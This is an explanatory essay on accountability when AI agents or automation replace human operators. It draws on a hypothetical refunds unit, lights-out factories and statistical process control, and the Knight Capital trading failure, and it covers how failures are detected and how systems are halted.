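# Who holds accountability when a business unit runs with no human operators

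## What accountability is and what human operators do for it

A business unit is a part of a company with its own task, such as a factory, a trading desk or a complaints department. Such units have usually had operators, who do or directly run the daily work and can see and change what the unit does as it happens. Automation has let some factories run whole shifts without operators. AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and take actions toward a goal without a person directing each step, are starting to replace operators in offices and shops. The company still has to answer to its customers, courts and regulators. Operators used to do much of the work this requires, and few job descriptions mentioned it.

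Suppose an online retailer has a refunds unit where a hundred clerks used to settle about 200 claims each a day. AI agents now make the same 20,000 decisions a day, with no human operators. For each claim, an agent looks up the order, the courier's tracking record, the customer's history and any photographs, and then pays, refuses, offers a replacement or asks for more evidence. A director of customer operations signs off the unit's monthly figures and has four other departments to run.

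One Tuesday the courier changes the codes in its tracking data, and parcels still in a depot appear as delivered. The agents apply the retailer's rules correctly to the wrong data and refuse refunds to 300 people a day whose parcels never came. Refusals rise from 2,000 to 2,300 a day, an increase that a busy week could also produce.

### Accountability, blame and liability

Whether anyone is accountable for those refusals depends on what the word means, and people use it loosely, often as a synonym for good conduct. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

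Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but the definition applies fairly easily to companies, since the actor can be an organisation and the forum can be a superior, a court, an auditor or a journalist. The retailer's forums include its board, a consumer regulator and the small-claims court.

The definition also excludes transparency and consultation. Publishing a log of all 20,000 daily decisions would make the retailer transparent, which Bovens treats as a precondition of accountability, but no particular forum would have to examine the log. Asking customers what refund policy they would like is consultation, which takes place before the conduct, while accountability concerns conduct that has already happened.

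Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, since some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens agrees with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because without it the actor is only supplying information. He prefers the broader word "consequences" to "sanctions" because forums also reward actors, and because an ombudsman with no power to punish can still get people their money back.

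AI agents do not meet this last condition. An agent can generate an explanation of a refusal on request, but in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out that a firm cannot discipline an AI system as it would an employee. "It's not like we're going to penalize the AI," one manager told them. The retailer can retrain an agent or switch it off, which may well fix the fault but does not discipline the agent. So the duty to answer has to rest on an accountable person, the named human who must answer for the unit's outcomes whether or not they run it. In the refunds unit, this is the director.

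Moral responsibility, unlike accountability, concerns whether someone deserves blame. The director may have to answer for the courier's change without having done anything blameworthy. Philosophers call a harm a responsibility gap when blame seems fitting but no person meets the conditions for it. Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished for harm, and it can exist without moral fault. The retailer may owe 300 people a day their money regardless of what anyone knew. If it paid them all promptly but never found out what went wrong, it would have met its liability without anyone accounting for what happened.

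Before a forum can judge, somebody has to establish the facts, assign causality and responsibility, apply standards to the conduct and to the reasons offered for it, and build the means to sanction. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* reproduces the 2015 passage in which Olsen sets out these tasks. Human operators used to supply much of the material for this work.

### What operators do without being asked

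If the clerks had still been in place, that Tuesday would have gone differently. By mid-morning, one of them takes a third angry call from the same town about a parcel that the tracking page shows as delivered, and she mentions it across the desk. She notices the pattern without being told to look for one, because she takes the calls herself and knows what a normal morning sounds like. She then stops work only on claims from that depot while a colleague rings the courier.

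The other contributions show up over months. Clerks judge exceptions. When a customer misses the thirty-day deadline because she was in hospital, and the rules don't cover that, the clerk pays the claim. Clerks also remember the reasons for rules. Someone knows that the demand for photographs of broken glassware followed a fraud three years ago, and can tell a new manager whether it is still worth the annoyance. Clerks report wrongdoing, too. If a manager orders them to refuse every first claim because half the customers will not try again, a hundred people know, and any of them may object or go to the regulator.

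Human operators can answer questions after something goes wrong. An investigator can ask a clerk what she saw and why she acted as she did, then compare her answer with a colleague's. The risk of losing her job also gives the clerk a reason to be careful. Bovens argues more generally that accountability works partly through prevention and anticipation.

Clerks get tired, follow bad orders and invent justifications after the fact. Human checking is also weaker than people assume. In the experiment that Wiles and colleagues ran, managers had twenty minutes to find planted errors in office documents. Those who believed an AI tool had drafted the documents scored 0.48 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of errors they caught with the share of their flags that were right. An AI agent's log may also be far more complete than a clerk's memory. Still, the retailer has lost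 a set of services that came free with the clerks' labour. It now has to buy them separately, and it may not know that they are missing.

### In, on and out of the loop

Operators can be removed to different degrees, usually described by the human's position relative to a loop. A human in the loop approves each action, a human on the loop watches and can step in, and a human out of the loop does neither.

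At 20,000 decisions a day, these positions require very different amounts of labour. A clerk who settled 200 claims in an eight-hour day spent about two and a half minutes on each. If checking a decision takes half as long as making it, keeping a human in the loop for every claim means replacing a hundred clerks with fifty reviewers, which loses half the saving in labour. Putting a human on the loop requires only an overseer, a person outside the daily work whose job is to watch the unit and who may intervene. But a unit running around the clock makes a decision about every four seconds, so one overseer can look at very few decisions. The director, who sees monthly figures, is out of the loop for any single claim.

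An agent can have a human in the loop for some steps of its work and not for others. Wiles and colleagues describe a hypothetical accounts-payable agent, "Heath Ledger", which matches invoices to purchase orders, asks staff for missing paperwork and schedules invoices for the next payment run with no human involvement. It cannot release the money until a manager signs.

Companies often set a threshold for human review, so that a claim goes to a person when the agent's confidence is low or the sum is large. LSI's *How AI adoption changes accountability across the organisation* (2025), a guide from the London School of Innovation, treats the threshold as a management decision about how much risk to accept. It suggests spot checks where harm is limited and reversible, as with most refunds, and a human decision where harm is serious or hard to undo. The guide also describes how decisions can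 shift from people to a model without anyone choosing this. For example, a recruitment team adopts a model's ranking for convenience, and the hiring managers eventually stop challenging the order. This is management advice from a school that sells courses, and it offers no data on how common such drift is. The drift is plausible, though, because each unchallenged ranking makes the next challenge seem less worth the trouble.

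### Who is left when the operators go

A unit with no operators still has people around it. The retailer has owners and directors. Designers write the agents' instructions and spending limits, a vendor supplies the underlying model, and maintenance staff keep the software running. Regulators oversee the company from outside. Each of them could take over some of what the clerks did.

| What operators did | Who could take it over | What stands in the way |
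|---|---|---|
| Noticing oddities | Maintenance staff; regulators, through complaints | Maintenance staff see whether the software runs, which it does; complaints reach a regulator late |
| Stopping work | A director or an engineer on call | They must first know of the fault, and may be able to halt only the whole unit |
| Judging exceptions | An overseer; designers, by writing new rules | The overseer sees only the claims that the agents pass on |
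| Remembering reasons | Designers and the vendor, through their records | Records tend to show what changed more fully than why |
| Reporting wrongdoing | Designers, maintenance staff, vendor employees | They are few, and seldom deal with customers |
| Answering questions | The accountable director, with designers and the vendor | None of them saw the decision, so they have to reconstruct it |

Owners are not in the table because they both serve as a forum and bear consequences. They can replace the directors, and they lose money when the unit fails. Regulators can demand explanations and impose penalties, and some can order a halt.

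The authority to stop the unit is the easiest thing to hand over, since a board can assign it in an afternoon. Noticing and reporting are much harder to transfer because they depended on having a hundred people in daily contact with customers, any of whom might find something strange or shameful. Aghion and Tirole (1997), whom Wiles and colleagues cite, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control that comes from having the information. The refunds director keeps full formal authority but has little real authority.

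LSI advises companies to name individuals, rather than committees, to own the business outcome, the model's risks, the quality of the data and the response to incidents, and to have the power to pause the system. Its test is whether, if an AI-enabled decision did harm tomorrow, the organisation could explain within days what happened, who owned which part of the chain, what evidence the decision rested on and what would change before a restart. The retailer might pass, provided it had named someone to own the courier's data. But the days are counted from when the harm is discovered, and naming an owner does not mean it will be discovered sooner.

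### How near practice is in late 2026

AI agents can already do much of the routine part of such work. The evaluation group METR measures this ability with a 50% time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, timed by how long human experts take, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. On METR's original tasks, that length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that take people far longer, and others that are more open-ended, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They concluded that capabilities are still improving rapidly but getting harder to measure.

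The Remote Labor Index, which is closer to ordinary commerce, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, and the three other models with a score in Anthropic's table scored between 17.9% and 21.3%.

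Other evidence from real workplaces is less favorable to the models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared a benchmark-based projection of 26.7 hours, at 80% success, with OpenAI's data on how its models perform inside the company. The projection was 133 times as long as the internal figure, which works out to about twelve minutes. Naam acknowledges objections, including that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible.

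A refund claim took a clerk under three minutes, which is within even the pessimistic figure, if research tasks are any guide to refunds. Reliability is the tighter limit, because success half the time would be useless to the retailer and even a 1% error rate would mean 200 wrong decisions a day. Running the unit is also a different task from settling a claim. It requires noticing that a courier's data have changed or that a rule no longer serves its purpose, and an agent has no automatic way to check that it has done this well. METR tested some open-ended work of that general kind by asking models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported, although newer models have risen within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

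Surveys can make the change in companies look further advanced than it is. In July, PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* (2026) reported that nearly one in four leaders work at companies that list AI agents on their organisation charts. PYMNTS got the figure from Forbes, which got it from the Harvard Business Review. It comes from the paper by Wiles and colleagues, of Boston University and the Boston Consulting Group's research institute. They surveyed 1,261 human resources and finance managers recruited through a commercial expert network. Of these, 23% reported AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart, and 31% said their leadership presents AI as an employee or teammate.

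The 23% is therefore a share of managers in two professions, and is weak evidence about the share of firms. The paper is about people who still review and approve what AI produces, so a place on the chart does not mean that the operators have gone.

Its experiment bears more directly on accountability. In January 2026, according to the dates in the AEA RCT Registry's *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026), the researchers gave managers the same five documents with errors planted in them. They told one group that an AI tool had drafted the documents, another that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had, and a third that a human employee called Alex had. Across all 813 managers in the analysis, the label made no significant difference.

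The "AI employee" label did make a difference among managers whose organisation charts already included AI agents. It lowered their accuracy score by about 7 points from 44, and raised their requests for a further review by 22 percentage points from 50%. These managers also assigned about 9 points in 100 less responsibility to themselves and about 8 more to the AI system. This is a subgroup result from a draft paper, and it needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it heavily, particularly as the subgroup is probably a couple of hundred people spread over three conditions. Still, the same pattern did not appear when managers were grouped by firm size, industry or their own use of AI.

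If the finding holds, the label leads managers to assign responsibility to something that cannot bear consequences, and to check less carefully. Wiles and colleagues suggest pairing each AI agent with a person who is ultimately responsible for its work. The refunds unit already has such a person, but the courier's error will reach the director only through the monthly figures, if it shows up in them at all.

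## How failures are noticed in factories with no workers on the floor

Manufacturers faced the refunds director's problem long before retailers did. A lathe running overnight can turn out bad parts for hours with nobody near enough to hear that it sounds wrong. Engineers measure what the machines do and set alarms on the measurements, which works well for the faults they foresaw.

A lights-out factory is a plant, or a shift in one, that produces with no workers on the floor. Robots load and unload the machines, driverless carts move parts between them, and software schedules the work and records the results. The name comes from the idea that such a plant could run in the dark, and journalists often call it a dark factory. Many companies run this way only at night. In 2025 the trade publication Manufacturing Dive described a manufacturer whose workers start the machine tools in the last hour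 or two of a shift and leave them running unsupervised overnight. At the Japanese machine-tool maker Okuma, according to Seisanzai Japan, operators make small batches by day and robots machine medium-sized batches by night.

### Who is still in the building

FANUC, a Japanese company that makes industrial robots and machine tool controls, uses its own robots to make parts for more robots. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes a plant that opened in 2018 with 13 robot cells, each with four to six machine tools and four to six robots. According to FANUC's *Introduction of Factories*, cells like these can run unmanned for long hours, including nights and weekends.

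Manufacturing Dive wrote that one FANUC factory "reportedly" runs for a month without much human input and builds 50 robots a day. *Direct input and output system*, a paper based on an interview with the engineer Tetsuro Mori, presents 720 hours (30 days) of unattended running as the concept behind FANUC's manufacturing system.

Reaching 720 hours is hard because the machines need routine upkeep. Mazak, another machine-tool maker, set the same target for a robot-loaded lathe at its British factory. In *e-Bot Cell proves itself at MAZAK* (2008), its machining manager, Dave Simkin, explains that the cutting fluid needs topping up, the magazine needs spares for worn tools, and the jaws that grip the part sometimes need changing. Mazak also kept an operator in the area to load a second machine by hand. FANUC has since automated some of these tasks. Its *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory* reports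 that a plant consolidated in June 2024 changes its lathe jaws and supplies its cutting fluid automatically.

It is therefore easier to believe now than in 2008 that a FANUC factory can run unattended for a month, but FANUC's descriptions of its factories don't give the longest unattended run or the number of workers. They do mention people who assemble spindles and heavy parts alongside robots. Anderson (2014), in *More Robots = More Jobs*, describes a crowd of visitors at FANUC's headquarters turning away from the machines to stare at a single worker, who seemed to be carrying cleaning or lubricating equipment.

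Accounts differ on whether people work in Xiaomi's phone factory in the Changping district of Beijing. BGR's *Xiaomi's Dark Robot Factory Can Make A Phone Every Second Without People* describes it as operating with no human workers on site. Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, made a narrower claim in a video reported by New Atlas: "100% of the key processes are automated." Duc (2026), in *Inside Xiaomi's near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds*, describes 11 production lines running around the clock, where people still load components into machines and move finished phones to the packaging equipment. SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* also lists supervision and maintenance as jobs that people still do.

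Schmidt, who visited at the company's invitation, reports in *Factory visit at Xiaomi* (2026) that one line makes 600 phones an hour with 220 employees, whereas a conventional factory needed about 450 to make 300 an hour. Labour per phone has fallen by about three quarters. Multiplying 220 by the plant's 11 lines would not give its total staff. Eleven lines at that pace would make nearly 58 million phones a year, but Xiaomi puts full capacity at a little over 10 million, so the lines cannot all be doing the same work at the same speed. Schmidt does not say how many of the 220 are technicians, planners or line workers.

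Staff can also run a plant remotely. For *探访“黑灯工厂”*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, 武 and 洪 (2026) visited an ore-processing plant owned by the steelmaker Ansteel. Robots patrol and clean around two large mills, while staff control the whole process from a centre two kilometres away. The reporters also went to Shenyang Machine Tool, where more than ten large machining centres work through the night and hardly anyone is in sight at ten in the evening. Software there monitors key areas for open flames and smoking, and the smoking check suggests that people still come in. The report gives no headcount for either plant. The closest to a small published headcount is for a Philips razor factory in the Netherlands with more than 120 robots. Manufacturing Dive put its quality staff at fewer than ten, but that count may leave out the people who maintain the robots.

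Wherever there is enough detail to check, such plants therefore turn out to have human workers. Operators have left the machines for a night, a weekend or possibly longer, but technicians, planners, loaders and controllers remain. In *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?*, Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues (2026) write only that a Chongqing car factory with over 2,000 robots and autonomous vehicles can "theoretically" operate without human labour. They also warn that Chinese firms have an incentive to exaggerate their robot purchases to collect subsidies.

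### From the sensor to the technician

Suppose a drill in such a plant goes blunt at two in the morning. A blunt drill needs more force, so the motor that turns it draws more current, and a sensor records the rise. When the reading crosses a threshold that engineers set beforehand, say 20% above the normal load, the controller raises an alarm. Depending on its program, it switches to a spare drill or stops the machine. If the machine stops, the system sends a message to the technician on call, who may be in the building, in a control room two kilometres away or asleep at home. The other cells keep working until they run out of parts to work on or space for finished ones.

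Parts made before the drill stopped may be faulty, so someone has to find the last part known to be good and hold back everything made since. This is easier in an automated plant, which can keep a record of every part and the readings taken while the machine was cutting it. At Tsukuba, robots also feed parts to a coordinate measuring machine, which checks their dimensions.

An unattended plant needs to keep running through minor faults, because there may be nobody there to restart it. When a camera at Tsukuba fails to locate a part, the robot tries again without stopping, and FANUC says this keeps the factory stable over long runs. Duc writes that the software at Xiaomi recalculates the pump pressure if the weather changes how thickly the adhesive flows.

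Automatic retries and corrections are sensible, but they can hide a fault while it grows. A camera with a dirty lens may keep succeeding on the third try all night. Adhesive from a bad batch may flow properly once the system raises the pressure, but still hold badly. Staff can catch these faults if the system counts retries and corrections and someone checks the counts. Otherwise, they notice only when the retries or corrections stop working.

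Technicians who answer alarms have better tools than they did a few years ago. Shanghai Putuo Media Center's *Schneider Electric Putuo factory boosts efficiency by 82% with AI-human collaboration* (2026) describes maintenance staff who see live readings through augmented-reality glasses while a language model recommends repairs from a database of past cases. The system reportedly cut maintenance time by 30%. Such a database is least useful for faults that have never occurred before. Those faults also require the most skill from technicians, who lose skill when they seldom work on the machines.

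### How long a small fault goes unnoticed

If engineers set the alarm threshold too close to normal, they will chase false alarms, and if they set it too far away, they will miss real faults. Statistical process control, which the American engineer Walter Shewhart introduced in the 1920s, gives them a way to set the threshold. They measure how much good parts vary and express this as a standard deviation. Then they plot each new measurement on a chart with limits three standard deviations above and below the average, and investigate any point outside the limits.

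For a shaft that should be 20.00 mm across, with a standard deviation of 0.01 mm, limits set three standard deviations either side are 19.97 and 20.03 mm. If the measurements are independent and normally distributed, 0.27% of shafts fall outside these limits even when nothing is wrong, or about one false alarm per 370 shafts.

Now a tool wears and the average moves by one standard deviation, to 20.01 mm. The upper limit is then only two standard deviations away, so about 2.28% of shafts fall outside the limits. The average wait for an alarm is 1 divided by 0.0228, or about 44 shafts, but there is a one-in-ten chance that 100 shafts go by without one.

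A delay of 44 shafts may not matter if the customer accepts anything from 19.95 to 20.05 mm, because almost all of them are still good and the alarm gives the technician time to change the tool. The delay is more serious when the plant measures only a sample. If it checks one shaft in twenty, it makes about 880 shafts before it has 44 measurements.

Engineers can set the limits closer together or further apart, at a price.

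| Limits, in standard deviations from the average | One false alarm in about | Shift of one standard deviation caught after about | Shift of two standard deviations caught after about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 parts | 6 parts | 2 parts |
| 3 | 370 parts | 44 parts | 6 parts |
| 4 | 15,800 parts | 740 parts | 44 parts |

False alarms increase with the number of charts. On a line that makes 600 phones an hour, one three-sigma chart produces a false alarm about every 37 minutes. Schmidt reports 49 test stations at Xiaomi. One such chart for each station would produce about 79 false alarms an hour, and technicians would soon stop checking them.

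One better remedy than wider limits is to plot the average of every four parts. The engineers then catch the one-sigma shift after about 25 parts, with a false alarm only about once in 1,480 parts. But they respond slightly more slowly to a sudden large fault, because the chart has no new point until the fourth part is finished.

This arithmetic applies only to properties that the plant measures. If the steel is too brittle but the plant measures only the diameter, the chart will look normal for as long as the plant runs, whatever limits it uses.

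Manufacturers fill gaps in automated detection one at a time. FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* describes a sheet-metal factory that opened in 2000 as the company's first attempt at full automation. To reduce defects, FANUC added checks in a third building, which began operating in 2016, on bending angles, the welding and position of studs, and the welds that hold cable clamps. Presumably someone had found those defects by other means. FANUC still lists visual inspection and screw inspection at Tsukuba as difficult to automate. A gap can also be expensive when the fault is in the plant's own equipment. *The Two-Cent Part That Shut Down a Factory for a Month* (Podgortsev, 2026) describes a kind of failure that nobody had thought to fit a sensor for.

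### What workers notice, and the right to stop the line

Workers on the floor can notice faults without a fixed list of properties to check. A machinist hears a cutter begin to chatter, or smells hot insulation before anything trips. A fitter feels a screw go in too easily. They often sense that something is wrong before they can say what it is. USTB's *AI + Production Centralized Control*, from a Chinese university with a long history in steel, acknowledges that efficiency in steelmaking still relies heavily on manual experience, and proposes to replace and enhance manual operation with a digital "brain, eyes, ears, and hands".

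Sensors can already detect many failures, sometimes better than people. A vibration sensor on a bearing can pick up damage well before anyone hears it. Robots are also taking over inspection rounds, as *Utilization of Robots for Autonomous Inspection in Offshore Unmanned Facilities* (2025) describes for sites where sending people is dangerous. Engineers still have to decide in advance where to put microphones and which sounds count as abnormal. Machine-learning models that flag any departure from normal reduce the need to list abnormal sounds, but they also raise false alarms, because most departures from normal are harmless.

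Toyota's production system relies partly on workers sensing that something is wrong. Anyone on the assembly line who suspects a problem can pull a cord or press a button, which lights a signal board and brings a team leader over. If the two of them resolve the problem before the car reaches a fixed point, the line keeps moving. Otherwise, it stops there. Workers can pull the cord on a weak suspicion, without measurements or proof, because a mistaken pull usually takes up only a minute of the team leader's time. Pulling the cord is also much less drastic than using a trading desk's kill switch, which cancels all of a system's orders at once.

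Toyota has an equally old tradition of machines that stop themselves. Sakichi Toyoda, whose loom business gave rise to the carmaker, built a loom that halted when a thread broke. A lights-out factory still has self-stopping machines, but no workers to pull a cord when they notice a problem.

How much a plant loses by removing its workers depends on the workers it had. Where managers blame workers for stopping the line, workers let faults pass. Workers also get tired at four in the morning, and nobody can see a shaft grow by a hundredth of a millimetre. A plant that replaces its workers with sensors will probably catch more of the faults its engineers anticipated and fewer of the others. Whether this is an improvement depends on how well the engineers know the process. They may know it much better after twenty years of cutting the same part than in the first months of making a new phone.

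### Tesla's retreat in 2018

The best-known failure of heavy automation, at Tesla, was of a different kind. The company tried to automate Model 3 production far beyond the industry norm and fell badly behind its targets. It tore out a complicated conveyor system and gave some of the robots' work back to people. Elon Musk admitted in 2018 that "excessive automation…was a mistake". BCG Henderson Institute cites his remark, along with the experience of Adidas's Speed Factories and a Stanley Black & Decker tool factory in Texas, as reasons to doubt that lights-out factories will become widespread.

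Tesla's managers could see the problem because cars were coming out too slowly, so the episode is weak evidence about faults that go unnoticed. It is better evidence of how many small adjustments assembly workers had been making that weren't in their job descriptions.

Eight years later the machines are better at some of that adjustment. Robots at Tsukuba use cameras to position their grip and can pick raw parts out of a jumbled bin. Tesla reports 90% automation at its Nevada plant and more in China, according to Manufacturing Dive. But the Nevada plant is known mainly for batteries and drive units, which are easier to automate than the final assembly of a car. The Chongqing factory makes whole cars, one every 60 seconds. At Xiaomi, though, people still clean camera lenses under a microscope, and Manufacturing Dive found no fully automated plant in the United States in 2025. Alex Shikany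 of the Association for Advancing Automation, an industry group, expected no complete shift to dark factories within five years.

### Failures that customers find first

Xiaomi's production ends with a functional test, an ageing test that simulates everyday use, and a retest. These should catch a dead camera or a weak antenna, but they might miss a fault that appears a year later if the ageing test does not reproduce its cause. For example, an adhesive seal might let in water only after a summer in hot cars. The tests would also miss damage during packing, because packing comes after the retest.

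A faulty gauge can do more harm than a missing one, because it makes bad parts look good. Suppose a probe that measures shafts wears until it reads 0.02 mm too small. Software that uses those readings to correct the lathe will make every shaft 0.02 mm too large, and the chart will show no error. Plants guard against this by regularly measuring a reference piece of known size. The check works as long as someone keeps it in the schedule and the reference piece is accurate.

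Design errors also go unnoticed, because the factory makes exactly what the drawing specifies and every test compares the product with the drawing.

Factories with workers on the floor can also miss defects. In 2016 Samsung learned of a fire risk in its Galaxy Note 7 from customers whose phones had caught fire. It recalled the phones and sent out replacements with batteries from a second supplier, but some of those caught fire too. Samsung traced the fires to defects inside the batteries and later added X-ray inspection. The factories that made the phones had ordinary workforces, but nobody on the line could have heard or smelled a flaw sealed inside a battery.

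The company learns of faults like these through returns, repair shops and complaints, all of which are slow. If complaints take two weeks to reach an engineer who sees the pattern, a line that makes 600 phones an hour around the clock will have made about 200,000 more, and the manufacturer may be liable for any harm they cause. People are also less likely to notice the pattern if the shops that sell the phones have replaced their refund clerks with AI agents.

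## How failures are stopped on automated trading desks

An automated trading desk has far less time to stop a failure than a phone maker, which can usually survive two weeks of faults that its customers have yet to report. In August 2012, a software error cost the American broker Knight Capital about $460 million in roughly 45 minutes, while senior staff watched unwanted positions pile up and technicians looked for the cause.

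### Who works around an automated desk

A trading desk is a team that buys and sells one family of products, such as shares or currencies, for clients or for the firm itself. On an automated desk, software handles most of the steps between the decision to trade and the trade itself. If a pension fund wants to sell two million shares, a single order would push the price down, so an algorithm splits the sale into thousands of small orders and spreads them over the day. A router sends each one to an exchange with willing buyers. On some desks, the software also decides what to trade and when. People don't approve the small orders individually, because there may be hundreds a second.

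The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) on an error at Citigroup shows who ran and oversaw one such desk in London. Traders entered orders and monitored the resulting positions. A service desk in the technology division watched the algorithms carry out those orders and could release any that the system had suspended. A risk team looked for signs that the bank was disrupting the market. Compliance staff, internal auditors and two regulators oversaw the desk less directly.

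The traders on an automated desk are its operators, although they monitor most orders and can intervene, rather than approving each one. The monitoring teams are overseers. Knight Capital had people in comparable roles, and they were at work on the morning its system failed.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order settling the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm, traces the failure back to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

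Knight's router sent smaller orders to the exchanges until each customer's order was filled. A function called Power Peg had once done part of this work, using a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to let its customers join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had previously switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

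At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing staff the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they arrived.

When trading opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter, and kept sending orders for customer requests it had already filled. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at nearly 1,500 trades a second.

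Senior staff at Knight saw the positions almost at once, in an account that held trades the system could not match to a customer's order. The account also held other kinds of positions, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. It had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected this to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen raised no alarms and didn't display the limits, so staff had to know them already. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy.

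Knight had no procedure for such an incident. Its technology team tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then began running Power Peg too.

By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold short $3.15 billion in 74 others, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy back. It lost over $460 million on these positions. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume and the price moved by more than 10%, so some other investors got worse prices than they should have and some got better ones.

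The firm was the only respondent in the case. It paid a $12 million penalty, accepted a censure and agreed to hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty equaled about 70 seconds of losses at that morning's average rate. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of their automated orders.

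Knight did account for the failure in Bovens's sense, and its owners bore most of the cost. No individual had to answer to the SEC in that case, neither the technician who missed a server nor the managers who had never required a second check. That check would have taken little effort and might have prevented the failure.

### Loss as a matter of minutes

A fault of this kind does damage from the first bad order until the last one. If the rate of loss is steady, the total is the rate multiplied by the time that passes. That time has three parts, which gives:

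loss = rate of loss × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

Detection ends when a person notices the problem or an automated control flags it. The decision phase ends when someone with the authority to halt the system decides to do so, or when a rule triggers the halt automatically. Stopping ends when the system sends its last order. Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10.2 million a minute.

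| Response | Minutes of faulty trading | Loss at $10.2 million a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Staff act on an email before the market opens | 0 | None |
| The router halts one minute after the open | 1 | $10 million |
| Staff deliberate for 20 minutes, then use a one-minute kill switch | 21 | $215 million |
| What happened | 45 | $460 million |

A kill switch that halted everything one minute after the open would therefore have saved about $450 million. It would have saved only $245 million if staff had first spent 20 minutes looking for the cause, and nothing if they had spent 44. These figures are rough because losses didn't build at a steady rate. The rate presumably rose when the attempted repair spread the fault to more servers, so the first minute probably cost less than the average.

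Knight's staff knew early that something was wrong. They spent most of the incident looking for the cause, though they could have disconnected the router without knowing it. The SEC concluded that technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

Without such guidance, people understandably hesitate to halt a router, because doing so cuts off customers at the busiest time of day and whoever orders a needless halt will have to explain it. Ten more minutes of a fault like Knight's would cost about $102 million. If a ten-minute halt costs the firm $2 million in lost business, it is worthwhile even when the chance of a real fault is only 2%. Much the same reasoning supports Toyota's rule that workers may stop the line on a weak suspicion.

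An automatic limit makes the decision to stop trading almost instant. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second, so they would have passed the account's $2 million limit in about a second. If Knight had connected that limit to the router, the firm would probably have had a small loss and some annoyed customers. One of its trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies.

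Neither a person nor a limit can reverse trades that have already gone through. A firm that halts after a minute still has to sell what it bought in that minute, perhaps at a bad price.

### Rules on stopping, and on who must watch

Knight broke a rule already in force, the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the SEC adopted in November 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that block orders above preset credit and capital limits and orders that look erroneous or duplicated. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) also requires the firm to review these controls at least once a year and its chief executive to certify each year that they comply.

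The certificate makes one person accountable for the controls, but Knight's case shows that it may give little assurance that they are adequate. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule. The rule required a statement that the controls did comply, a difference the chief executive had not noticed. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates in a report with a similar mistake, and all of them believed that Knight was compliant. In its reviews, Knight had never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

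A better review would have cost little compared with Knight's losses. PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely* reports the regulator's estimate that about 500 brokers each spend about 160 hours a year complying with the rule. With outside hardware and software, that comes to roughly $92,000 per firm, an amount Knight lost every half-second.

FINRA, which supervises American brokers, says in its guidance *Market Access Rule* that the chief executive's certificate is based on periodic tests of the controls. FINRA also requires people who design, develop or significantly modify trading algorithms to register. The regulator therefore knows who the individual designers are, which is seldom the case in factories or refund units.

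The European Union's rules deal more directly with how quickly a firm can stop. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6, requires firms to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange they use. Firms must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Knight's staff lacked this information when they looked at the mixed account.

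Cancelling orders would not have been enough at Knight, because the router would have kept sending new ones. RTS 6 also requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorder in the market, and to test their arrangements for doing so every year. Its "execution throttles" disable a trading system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated staff member turns it back on. A throttle would have suited the fault on the eighth server, which kept repeating the same orders.

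RTS 6 requires alerts within five seconds of an event. At the rate Knight lost money, a five-second delay would have cost about $850,000, and any further loss would have depended on how quickly someone responded to the alert.

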